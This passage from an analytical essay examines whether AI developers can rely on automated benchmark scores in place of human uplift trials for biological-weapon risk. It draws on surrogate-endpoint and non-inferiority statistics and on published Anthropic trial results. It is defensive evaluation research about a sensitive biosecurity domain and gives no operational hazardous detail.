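Nobody expects all of those participants to succeed. But to justify a lower figure, the developer has to argue about how N's unfamiliar replies would affect people's performance, and the main evidence is usually N's automated scores.

### The surrogate paradox

In medical research, a surrogate is a measurement used in place of the outcome researchers care about, such as blood pressure for strokes. In a bridging argument, automated scores are a surrogate for uplift.

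The best-known failure of a surrogate is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. Doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them, believing this would save lives. CAST's investigators took patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats and randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or take a placebo. They reported in 1991 that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

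This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. It can happen when a treatment also affects the outcome without going through the surrogate. The usual explanation for CAST is that the drugs could trigger fatal heart rhythms, a risk nobody could have predicted from the number of extra beats they suppressed.

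With AI models, the "treatment" is whatever the developer changed between R and N. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from the training data and, in the same update, trains the model to respond with questions about what users have already tried. The model's virology scores fall, but novices might get further with it because their answers would show what has gone wrong. This update would be an exception even if higher scores had gone with higher uplift across all previous models.

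A correlation between scores and uplift is better evidence when N differs from R in the same ways that earlier models differed from each other. If those models differed mainly in size, the correlation supports a bridging argument when N is a smaller version of R, but gives much less support when N is an update that changed how the model converses.

### Anthropic's trials of three models

Testing whether uplift rises with scores requires trials of several models on the same task, but few developers have published any uplift trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, listed an uplift trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic.

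Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a safety report released with the model in early 2025, describes two trials of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for how a hypothetical attacker could acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without safeguards. One trial recruited participants through an outside company, Sepal, and the other used Anthropic staff. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

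Anthropic then ran a trial of its next two models, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes. The task was the same, the groups had 8 to 10 people each, all of them from outside the company, and Deloitte again did the grading. The results were as follows:

| Model and participants | Average score without the model | Average score with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
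| Sonnet 3.7, Sepal | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 |
| Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 |
| Sonnet 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Opus 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Sonnet 4 gave more uplift than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, when both were graded with the same rubric. This table shows the opposite order because Deloitte updated its rubric between the two evaluations. Under the new version, Sonnet 3.7's uplift ratio was 1.53, about 0.6 lower than under the old one. That drop is more than three times the remaining gap between the two models.

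These are ratios of average marks for written plans, so they aren't comparable with ratios of success rates such as those in the Active Site trial. Every participant in the Claude 4 and Sonnet 3.7 trials made critical errors. If success had meant writing a plan free of critical errors, uplift would have been zero for all three models.

Anthropic also reported how the three models did on tests without participants. The uplift figures here are those under the updated rubric:

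| | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology tasks | lowest | 0.55 and 0.64 | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | middle | lowest | highest |
| Creative biology questions | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Weapons-knowledge questions answered better than experts, of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 did at least as well as Sonnet 4 on all of these tests and gave more uplift, as monotonicity predicts. However, the participants used an early version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final version.

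Monotonicity can't be used to predict whether Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 gives more uplift, because each scored higher on some tests. A developer who looked only at the last three rows would have found that Sonnet 4 scored no higher than Sonnet 3.7 and concluded that it gave no more uplift, but its measured uplift was slightly higher. A developer who looked only at the knowledge questions would have been badly wrong about Opus 4, which scored one question lower than Sonnet 3.7 but gave far more uplift. Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. Of the four rows of test results, only the long virology tasks ranked the three models in the same order as their measured uplift. Those tasks require a model to complete a process with many steps instead of answering separate questions.

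### Later trials and the number of participants

Anthropic has since repeated the virology protocol trial, the one with 18 possible critical failures, on several models. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, it reported an uplift of 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, each compared with its own internet-only group. The models' scores on most tests would suggest the same order, although the Opus 4.5 groups had four days for the task and the Opus 4 groups had two.

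The pattern did not hold for the next model, Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that people using it scored an average of 0.52, compared with 0.61 for people using Opus 4.5, and made more critical errors. Opus 4.6 had done better than Opus 4.5 on creative biology questions (0.60 against 0.52) and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test, but slightly worse on both long virology tasks. Since it wasn't better on everything, the result doesn't strictly contradict the idea that uplift always rises with capability, but it does show that people in a trial can score lower with a newer model even when the model's own scores are mostly equal or better.

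Anthropic pointed out that the Opus 4.6 groups had three days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four, though both had 16 hours in total. In a separate trial on creative biology, it found no significant difference between the two models.

Mythos Preview then scored higher than Opus 4.6 on both long virology tasks and on the Virology Capabilities Test, and its users made fewer critical errors. But in another trial, ten biologists with PhDs devised scenarios for a catastrophic attack, and the graders judged the results to be in line with those of earlier models. Across these trials, uplift has tended to rise with scores, though there was one reversal and a few cases showed no visible change.

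The trials had so few participants that chance could explain the exceptions and some of the agreement. The protocol trials had 10 people using Opus 4.5, 10 using Opus 4.6 and 12 using Mythos Preview, and the internet-only group for the last two models had 6. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller trial from 2024, in which eight people attempted basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, and a model can't add much on tasks that people can already do without it.

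The acquisition-planning trial could detect smaller differences between models if its participants varied less. If the "±13%" in Anthropic's results is the standard deviation among participants, a comparison of two groups of ten has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 17 points and would usually miss much smaller ones. The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was 21 points, so the trial probably ranked those two correctly. If the figure is instead a margin of error for the average, individual participants varied by more than 13 points, and the ranking is less certain.

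The difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 is far too small for such a trial to detect. With an internet-only score of 25%, ratios of 1.70 and 1.53 correspond to average scores about 4 points apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, Anthropic would have needed about 165 people in each group, more than Active Site recruited for its entire trial.

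## Which scores to compare, and what counts as not higher

Even if uplift never fell as capability rose, the bridging argument could still fail if the scores didn't reflect an improvement in the new model. The tests might leave out an ability that helps people, or be too easy or too short to detect the improvement.

### What biology tests cover

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench, and parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

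| Ability | How the three tests cover it |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, largely in the style of a science quiz |
| Finding mistakes in a protocol | LAB-Bench, with artificial errors in published protocols |
| Troubleshooting an experiment | Virology Capabilities Test, often with images |
| Planning | LAB-Bench, for some tasks such as designing a protocol |
| Reading a novice's photographs of failed work | Indirectly, through images that the question writers chose |
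| Guiding a novice over days or weeks | Not at all |

The writer of a test question picks an image that shows the problem and asks something precise about it. A novice may photograph the wrong thing or, like many participants in the Active Site trial, never send a photograph. A model that asks for a picture at the right moment could help such people much more than one that waits for them to send it, even if the two models have identical test scores.

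The same goes for guidance over time. A test question includes all the details needed to answer it, whereas a novice in the fifth week of a project leaves things out and misremembers what they did in the third. The model has to detect these gaps and errors and respond with questions.

An ability missing from the comparison undermines a bridging argument only if the new model (N) is better at it than the reference model (R). Ho and Berg discuss the objection that written tests ignore physical skill, which people learn by doing. This objection matters less here than for a safety case based on tests alone, because a laboratory trial of R has already measured how much a lack of physical skill held its users back. They also discuss the difficulty of getting access to a laboratory, which a trial doesn't measure if it provides one.

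A general measure of capability can't replace missing scores. Vanschoren (2025) warns in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model can be behind the frontier on general tests and still be dangerous in an area those tests don't measure.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on these tests is a good sign that a model adds minimal biological risk, but that a good result is highly ambiguous. This is because helping a novice takes several abilities at once. Being unable to troubleshoot a simple experiment may be enough to make a model useless, but a model that can do it may still lack the other abilities.

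McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state in advance which scores would "rule out" a dangerous capability. In their invented example, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skill. Further testing is needed if the model scores above 60%.

Developers need a bridging argument only above such thresholds, where scores are hardest to interpret. The argument depends on whether the difference between two good scores is informative.

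### Tests at their ceiling

If both models score close to the maximum, the difference between their scores contains almost no information. Suppose a test has 200 questions, of which 178 are easy for both models and 10 have wrong answer keys, so that a correct answer earns nothing. Only the other 12 questions can separate the models. R answers 6 of them correctly and scores 92%, while N answers all 12 and scores 95%. N's success rate on the hard questions is double R's, but its overall score is only 3 points higher. A model much stronger than N would also score 95%, so a developer who compared the two would find the stronger model's score "no higher".

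Ho and Berg report that models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP by June 2025. Scores on some tests, including WMDP's biology questions, had levelled off well below 100%, and McCaslin and colleagues quote an analysis that attributes this partly to errors in the questions. A ceiling can therefore be hard to recognise from the score alone.

The Virology Capabilities Test was the exception. Ho and Berg think Anthropic was mistaken to call it saturated. Anthropic's reason was that models had overtaken the human experts, who averaged 22.1%, but the best score was still only 43.8%. Once models overtake experts, a test is less useful for ruling out danger, but it can still distinguish between models. In April 2026, this test still separated Claude Mythos Preview from Claude Opus 4.6.

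Drug regulators have the same worry about trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial unable to detect differences makes the treatments look more similar than they are, which makes a false pass more likely. Its preferred check is to include a third group on placebo. If the old drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial couldn't have detected much. A developer could similarly run a third model on the tests. It should be known to be stronger than R, because a weaker model would only show that the tests can detect differences below R's score.

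### When a lower score doesn't show lower ability

On a test that is far from its ceiling, chance is the next problem. Suppose R answers 140 of 200 questions correctly (70%) and N answers 136 (68%). The questions are a sample of those the writers could have asked, and another sample would have given a different gap. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

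√(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the true difference is −2 + 1.645 × 4.6, which is about +5.6 points. N scored lower, but the data don't exclude a real gain of 5 points. Put another way, a model that is truly 3 points better than R would score no higher on such a test about a quarter of the time.

The developer can do better than this, because both models answered the same questions. The results might look like this:

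| | N right | N wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R right | 126 | 14 |
| R wrong | 10 | 50 |

Some questions are harder than others for every model. A paired comparison removes this variation by looking at the 24 questions that only one model got right. The standard error falls to 2.4 points and the upper limit to +2.0. If the models had disagreed on 40 questions (22 that only R got right and 18 that only N did), the scores would still have been 70% and 68%, but the upper limit would have been +3.2. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from the two percentages alone, so developers should also publish the number of disagreements.

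The calculation assumes the questions are unrelated. But tests often include several questions about one experiment, and a model that misunderstands the experiment may get them all wrong. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a version of the comparison for such clustered data. If the 200 questions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the upper limit would rise from +2.0 to about +4.0.

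Models also give different answers when asked the same question twice. A model's score can vary between runs by more than the published gap between two models, according to Chandrahas (2026) in *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but the comparison is fair only if the developer treats both models alike. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a model averages 47.3% and scores 68.8% on its best run. Comparing one model's best run with the other's average could therefore make two identical models look 21.5 points apart.

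Leaked questions can bias the comparison in either direction. If N was trained on some of the questions, its score is too high, which could lead to an unnecessary trial but not to a false pass. The danger is a false pass, which can happen when R was trained on leaked questions and N wasn't, perhaps because the developer cleaned up the training data in between. Say R would get 70% of unseen questions right but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 200. R then scores 73%, and if N is truly 3 points better, it only ties. Efforts to keep questions off the internet, like those made for the Virology Capabilities Test, help. A developer can also write new questions after training both models.

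### Several tests at once

The bridging argument requires that N not score higher than R on any relevant test. Almost no model could meet this requirement if it were applied literally. Even if N and R were equally good, N would score higher on about half the tests by luck, and the probability that it would score higher on none of ten independent tests is about 0.1%.

Counting only statistically significant increases can miss real ones, because a null result doesn't rule out an increase. With 200 questions, an unpaired comparison and a score of 70% for R, N could score 77% without the increase being significant at the one-sided 5% level. Statisticians usually require stronger evidence from each test when there are many, to avoid false discoveries. Chandrahas reanalysed a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for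 the 36 possible pairs. This caution is sensible when someone claims that one model is better, but it makes it easier for a developer to conclude that N is *not* better with every test added. In the example above, even a score of 80% for N would not be significantly higher after correcting for ten tests.

The developer should have to show that the newer model, N, does not score higher. To do this, the developer chooses a margin, the largest increase that still counts as no increase, and shows for each test that the upper limit on N's gain is below it. Because N has to pass every test, the developer doesn't need to correct for false passes. But this requirement also makes it harder for a model that hasn't improved to pass. If such a model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. The developer can raise that chance by using longer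 tests, or by choosing a few relevant ones before seeing any results.

### Choosing the margin

Margins vary with the purpose. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, uses 2 points and recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses 10 points to test whether models do equally well in both languages. Twelve models passed, although four had real differences of up to 4.8 points on a subset of matched puzzles. Such differences may not matter for puzzles, but a developer who used the same margin for virology could overlook most of the progress between two generations of models.

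Small margins require long tests. If R and N are equally good and disagree on 12% of questions, as in the first paired example, a developer needs about 820 questions for an 80% chance of showing that any gain is below 3 points. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, but it is one of the saturated tests. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a 3-point margin to test whether compressed models write code as well as the originals. With 542 paired tasks, models of two sizes narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051).

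The European Medicines Agency's draft says that investigators who can't run a large enough trial should admit this rather than choose whatever margin they can achieve. It also strongly discourages changing the margin after seeing the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one the data support. In the paired example that would be 2.0 points, and a regulator could then decide whether that is small enough.

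To decide this, the regulator needs to know what a score point means for people. Drug regulators start from the outcome in patients. The US regulator, the FDA, gives the example of reteplase, a drug for heart attacks. Placebo-controlled trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA wanted any new drug to keep at least half of the benefit at that lower limit, so the reteplase trial had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. The trial ruled this out, and the FDA approved reteplase.

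For a bridging argument, the equivalent starting point is the gap between the trial's upper bound and the threshold, which was 3 points in the invented trial of 800 people. If each score point adds s points of uplift, the largest safe margin is 3/s score points. The conclusion about N holds if s is below 1.5 with the paired upper limit of +2.0, or below about 0.54 with the unpaired limit of +5.6.

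Nobody has a good estimate of s. Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 give a rough idea of how uncertain it is. Their users' plans differed by 21 points, while the models' own scores differed by 28 points on one long virology task and 8 points on the other. Depending on the task, one point of model score therefore corresponded to 0.75 or 2.6 points on the plans, so a 3-point margin in model score could mean a difference of about 2 points or about 8 on the plans.

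### Small gains that add up

Suppose a developer ignores gains of up to 3 points and compares each new model with the one before it. R scores 70% in the year of the trial, and each of the next five models scores 3 points higher than the last. Every comparison passes, but the fifth new model scores 85%, which is 15 points above R, the only model tested in a human trial. If each score point adds half a point of uplift, the upper bound on uplift has risen from 7 to 14.5 points, above the threshold of 10.

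Medical researchers call this "biocreep". *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment passes its trial and becomes the comparator for the next. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about stents and artificial valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. Poorly run trials increase the risk. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants end up with the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%.

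Small differences ignored in successive comparisons are probably more likely to add up for AI models than for drugs. A new drug may be slightly better or slightly worse than the last, so some of the differences cancel out. AI developers try to make each model more capable, so most of the ignored differences are gains.

The strict rule slows the drift. In the paired example, a model that is truly 3 points better has about a 5% chance of passing if the upper limit on its gain has to be below 3, compared with about 50% if the developer ignores measured gains below 3. But on a very long test, most models with a true gain of 2 points pass even under the strict rule.

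The more reliable remedy is to compare every new model with the one people used in the trial. In the example, the model that scored 76% would be 6 points above R and would fail. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo-controlled trials. Comparing every new model with R requires the developer to keep R available for years and run it on each new test, since models will eventually reach the ceilings of the tests from the time of the trial.

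It also requires a starting point backed by good evidence. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* notes that showing two treatments are equivalent achieves little if neither has much evidence in its favour. OpenAI, for instance, compared gpt-oss with o3, but that chain of comparisons did not begin with a trial.

### Forecasting uplift from scores

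Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose going beyond "higher" or "not higher". They would fit a regression to past trials, of the form

U ≈ β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where U is uplift, each B is a model's score on one test, and each β is the change in uplift per score point. A developer would enter a new model's scores to get a forecast. They suggest this for minor updates, with human trials as spot checks and whenever the forecast exceeds a set threshold.

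This would supply the missing value of s for each test. It could also handle a model that is better than R at some things and worse at others, which the bridging argument does not cover. And it would make predictions that a later trial could prove wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues don't say how many trials they would need. With three tests, the formula has four unknowns, so it would fit four trials perfectly even if scores had nothing to do with uplift. A common rule of thumb is at least ten observations for each predictor, which means 30 trials. If each cost $1.9 million, as the Active Site trial did, the total would be $57 million. Even 30 trials might not be enough to separate the effects of the three tests, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

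The published evidence falls far short of this. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine studies of harmful tasks, but only five report uplift as a number. Claude Sonnet 3.7 appears in three of those five, and its uplift ratio ranges from 1.3 to 2.1 even though its test scores were the same. A regression would therefore have to use trials with the same task and grading. Anthropic's virology protocol trials are probably the longest such series, and they cover only five models.

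Suppose the models in five trials scored 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on the same test, and measured uplift typically misses the fitted line by 3 points. For a new model that scores 60, the one-sided 95% upper limit on measured uplift is 7.7 points above the forecast. For a model that scores 85, it is 13.6 points above, which is more than the threshold in the invented trial. With 30 trials spread over the same range, the limits would be 5.2 and 6.1 points above the forecasts.

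These limits assume that the relationship stays linear beyond the highest score in the data, and there is little reason to expect that. In the rough calculation for Anthropic's virology protocols, a straight line through the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would predict a 1.4% chance of a flawless protocol at an average of 1.8 critical failures, instead of 15%. New models are usually stronger than the ones in past trials, so developers would often be forecasting beyond the highest score. A saturated test would cause the opposite problem, because its score and its contribution to the forecast would stop rising.

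Vaccaro and colleagues express U as the ratio of scores with the model to scores without it, which also creates difficulties. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. They treat this as a warning of a new capability, but a regression can't use an infinite value, so the most worrying trials would drop out of the data. The ratio is also limited when people do well without the model. If they average 25% and the top mark is 100%, it can't exceed 4, yet Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth detecting.

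The spot checks are therefore essential, especially for models with a low forecast, because those models would not reach a threshold that triggers a trial. The spot checks would also have to be large. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. If 10% of people succeed without a model and the concern is a rise to 20%, each spot check would need about 325 people per group, more than four times as many as in the Active Site trial.

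## Changes in elicitation, tools and reasoning

A score depends on both the model and its set-up, meaning the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing the tester allows. The comparisons so far have treated it as a property of the model alone. A different set-up can change a score by more than any sensible margin, and sometimes it changes which of two models scores higher.

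In 2026, Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their settings for how long to reason. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the updated one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. Anthropic doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, and they may be due to chance. But a developer comparing Opus 5, as the new model, with Mythos 5, as the reference model, would have found the new model 0.03 higher on the old version of the test and 0.04 lower on the updated version.

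Tools can have a much larger effect. Suppose the people in the trial used R in a plain chat window. Without tools, R scores 65 and N scores 63, so N appears no more capable than R. But the product people will use lets N search the web and run code, and with those tools N scores 80.

| | Plain chat | With search and code execution |
|---|---|---|
| R | 65 (what trial participants used) | 78 |
| N | 63 | 80 (what the public will use) |

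Participants in the trial used R without tools, so the relevant comparison is between R's score of 65 without tools and N's score of 80 with them. Most of this difference comes from the tools, since R would have reached 78 with the same ones. If each score point adds half a point of uplift, the trial's upper bound rises from 7 points to 14.5 for N, well over the threshold of 10. For R with tools it rises to 13.5, so the trial's conclusion wouldn't carry over even to the same model once it had the tools.

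### What has to match

Testing both models in the same way is therefore not enough. Let S(M, e) be the score of model M with set-up e. The developer needs to know whether

S(N, e_use) ≤ S(R, e_trial),

where e_trial is how participants used R and e_use is how people will use N. What the developer usually has is S(N, e_test) ≤ S(R, e_test), with a single testing set-up for both models. This can stand in for the other inequality only if three things are alike: how the developer scored R, how participants used R, and how people will use N.

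In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues chose models for their high scores on tests of protocols, virology and cloning, but participants had four hours of general training and averaged 23 prompts a day. Over eight weeks, each participant used between almost nothing and 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic now allows a model a million tokens for one attempt at one of its biology tests, which is roughly what the heaviest user in the trial used in the whole eight weeks. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, since software agents often reread their own earlier work.

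This kind of mismatch can let a model pass the comparison even when its tools haven't changed. Suppose R and N both score 70 when experts write the test prompts. When the questions are worded as novices would type them, R scores 45 and N scores 60, because N requests missing details and detects when a user has described the wrong thing. Expert prompts already contain those details, so they hide N's advantage. N therefore passes the comparison, even though novices get more help from it than the trial's participants got from R.

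Evaluators have good reason to prefer expert prompting, since a tester who wants to show that a model can't do something should try as hard as possible to make it succeed. But when evaluators compare how much two models would help novices, expert prompting can remove the difference that novices would see.

Uplift could grow substantially if novices were able to use more of a model's existing capability. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, one of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, models alone scored 0.492 and novices using models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. The novices scored lower even though they could consult several models for hours and order reports from Gemini Deep Research, a system that searches the internet, while the researchers gave the models each question without worked examples or further conversation. If novices could make full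 use of a new model that also scored 0.492 alone, their accuracy on the first test would nearly double.

The opposite happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. Novices with models scored 0.278, and the best model alone scored 0.211. Conversation, cross-checking and search apparently brought out abilities that the standard test missed. However, a few participants found the questions online in full, which may explain part of the gap, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early.

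A developer could look for differences in ease of use by scoring R and N on real messages from novices. Active Site recorded its participants' chats, which would supply realistic opening questions. Later messages are less useful because they respond to R's outputs, and N's would have been different.

### Longer reasoning and larger token budgets

Recent models can reason at length before answering, and as agents they can work on a task over many steps. Both use tokens, so testers usually limit how many a model can use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how such limits affect scores. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study covered 12 models and seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking, though only two of the models were tested on all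 seven.

Each attempt on the five benchmarks outside hacking could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a model's context window filled up, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary. Models could also submit answers repeatedly, with feedback on whether each answer was right in one condition and no feedback in another. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual token limits, and newer models usually scored higher when the limits were large.

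AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how token limits affect models' performance on hacking tasks. It reports a model's "time horizon", which here means the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes with 80% reliability. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a tester who used only the lower limit would have missed much of the progress from one model to the next.

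Changes in elicitation, tools and reasoning break a bridging argument's premise that elicitation is comparable, and the resulting errors are mostly false passes. R and N can score the same under a tight token limit even though N does better as soon as users can afford a longer run. As the cost per token falls, more people can afford large budgets, so even a limit that matched normal use at release becomes too low later.

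How far this applies to laboratory work is uncertain. According to AISI, extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. A novice growing cells waits days to see whether a step worked, and a model that thinks for longer can't shorten that wait. But software can check a DNA design immediately, and the models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong sequences and reagents at the design stage. Larger computing budgets might therefore raise uplift in cloning while doing little for cell culture.

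The trial offers weak evidence on this. Among participants with models, those who used more tokens per session were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). But participants chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying may have asked the most questions.

Giving both models the same token limit can also bias the comparison. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut off six models' answers to mathematics problems at limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell much faster for some models than for others. If N reasons at greater length than R, a tight limit will tend to stop N before it reaches an answer, making it look weaker than it is. If R reasons at greater length, N looks stronger than it is, and the developer may run an unnecessary trial.

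Short tests can also overstate a new model's abilities. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on its automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. It then asked each model to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000 and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one delivered 17 unranked designs and the other delivered none, because the model got stuck verifying its own work. Three runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the automated tests overstated the newer model's abilities in this case. A bridging argument based on those tests would then be too strict.

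### The token allowance for Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, outside reviewers questioned whether Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5.1 enough tokens on one of its tests. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a numerical score from an undisclosed measurement, and has to predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that score highly. Anthropic allowed two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens per attempt. The comparison group was 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, who were told to spend no more than two to three hours.

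Mythos 5.1 did at least as well on the test as Opus 5, the previous best model. Anthropic had set two thresholds for notable performance, the 75th percentile of the human group and the group's best score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on sequence design.

The reviewers accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the model couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. But they objected that models are known to benefit from large token budgets on difficult tasks, and that scores on this task still had room to rise. They estimated that the humans had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and cited a price of about $50 for a million tokens and pay of roughly $150 to $250 an hour. Those figures alone give a larger gap, because two to three hours of work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise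 the token budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the present level. They also said that without more information they couldn't be sure the model had underperformed.

AISI's work partly supports the objection. In its hacking and software tasks, an agent typically uses millions of tokens to do what takes a person an hour. The RNA test is largely data analysis and programming, so a similar figure might apply if Anthropic counts tokens the same way.

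Anthropic also ran the test with a larger allowance of two million tokens and 24 hours, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But in that version the model was also given eight graded reports of earlier attempts by another model, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra tokens.

Giving all the models the same million tokens supports the comparison between them only if their order stays the same at other allowances, and the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 didn't. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was modestly ahead with the standard allowance but slightly behind on all measures but one in the longer version. The standard test would therefore have been stricter than the longer one if Mythos 5 were the reference model, and more lenient if Opus 5 were.

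### Search, code and agent tools

When a developer adds tools after testing a model, or adds them to the product but not to the test, the elicitation premise fails and the new model looks weaker than it will be in use. This can happen without any change to the model itself. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once someone builds further tools on top of the models, such as friendlier interfaces or links to laboratory automation. They say that Biomni Lab, a later system specialised in biology, makes far fewer errors in sequence analysis and protocols, the kind that held back the trial's participants in cloning.

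Not every gain from tools turns into uplift. Participants in a trial can already search the internet, so a model that searches for them partly repeats what they could do themselves. If N's score rises from 63 to 80 mainly because it can look up facts, uplift may rise by less than the score suggests. Code execution is different, because few novices could write the analysis themselves. A developer can distinguish these gains by scoring the model with each tool separately.

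The ranking of models can also depend on the resources. Anthropic ran another test, in which models predict which altered versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble correctly, under five conditions. Mythos 5.1 scored highest of all the models both with no added resources and with one general set of protein data to learn from, but it scored slightly below Opus 5 with two other data sets. A developer applying the bridging argument to Mythos 5.1, with Opus 5 as the reference model, could have reached either verdict by choosing the condition.

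Both models had interpreted the misleading parts of the data in similar ways, which gave Anthropic a plausible reason not to read the lower scores as a loss of ability. But whoever applies the rule "no higher on any relevant test" has to specify which resources count as relevant before anyone sees the results. The natural choice is the resources N's users will have.

### Image input

If R accepted only text and the tests consist only of text, N's ability to read a novice's photographs does not affect the scores. Score sufficiency then fails, and the error makes a false pass more likely. Meta, for example, faced this problem when it released models with image input.

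Adding an image test shows that the argument fails but doesn't repair it. R can't take the test, so N inevitably scores higher. The developer then needs separate evidence that reading images adds little to uplift.

The Active Site trial provides a little evidence about the effect of image reading. Its models could read images, but the number of images a person uploaded didn't predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.52). This may be because the models of mid-2025 read laboratory photographs poorly, or because people mostly uploaded photographs after something had gone wrong. In either case, the result provides little evidence about how much a model that reads them well would help.

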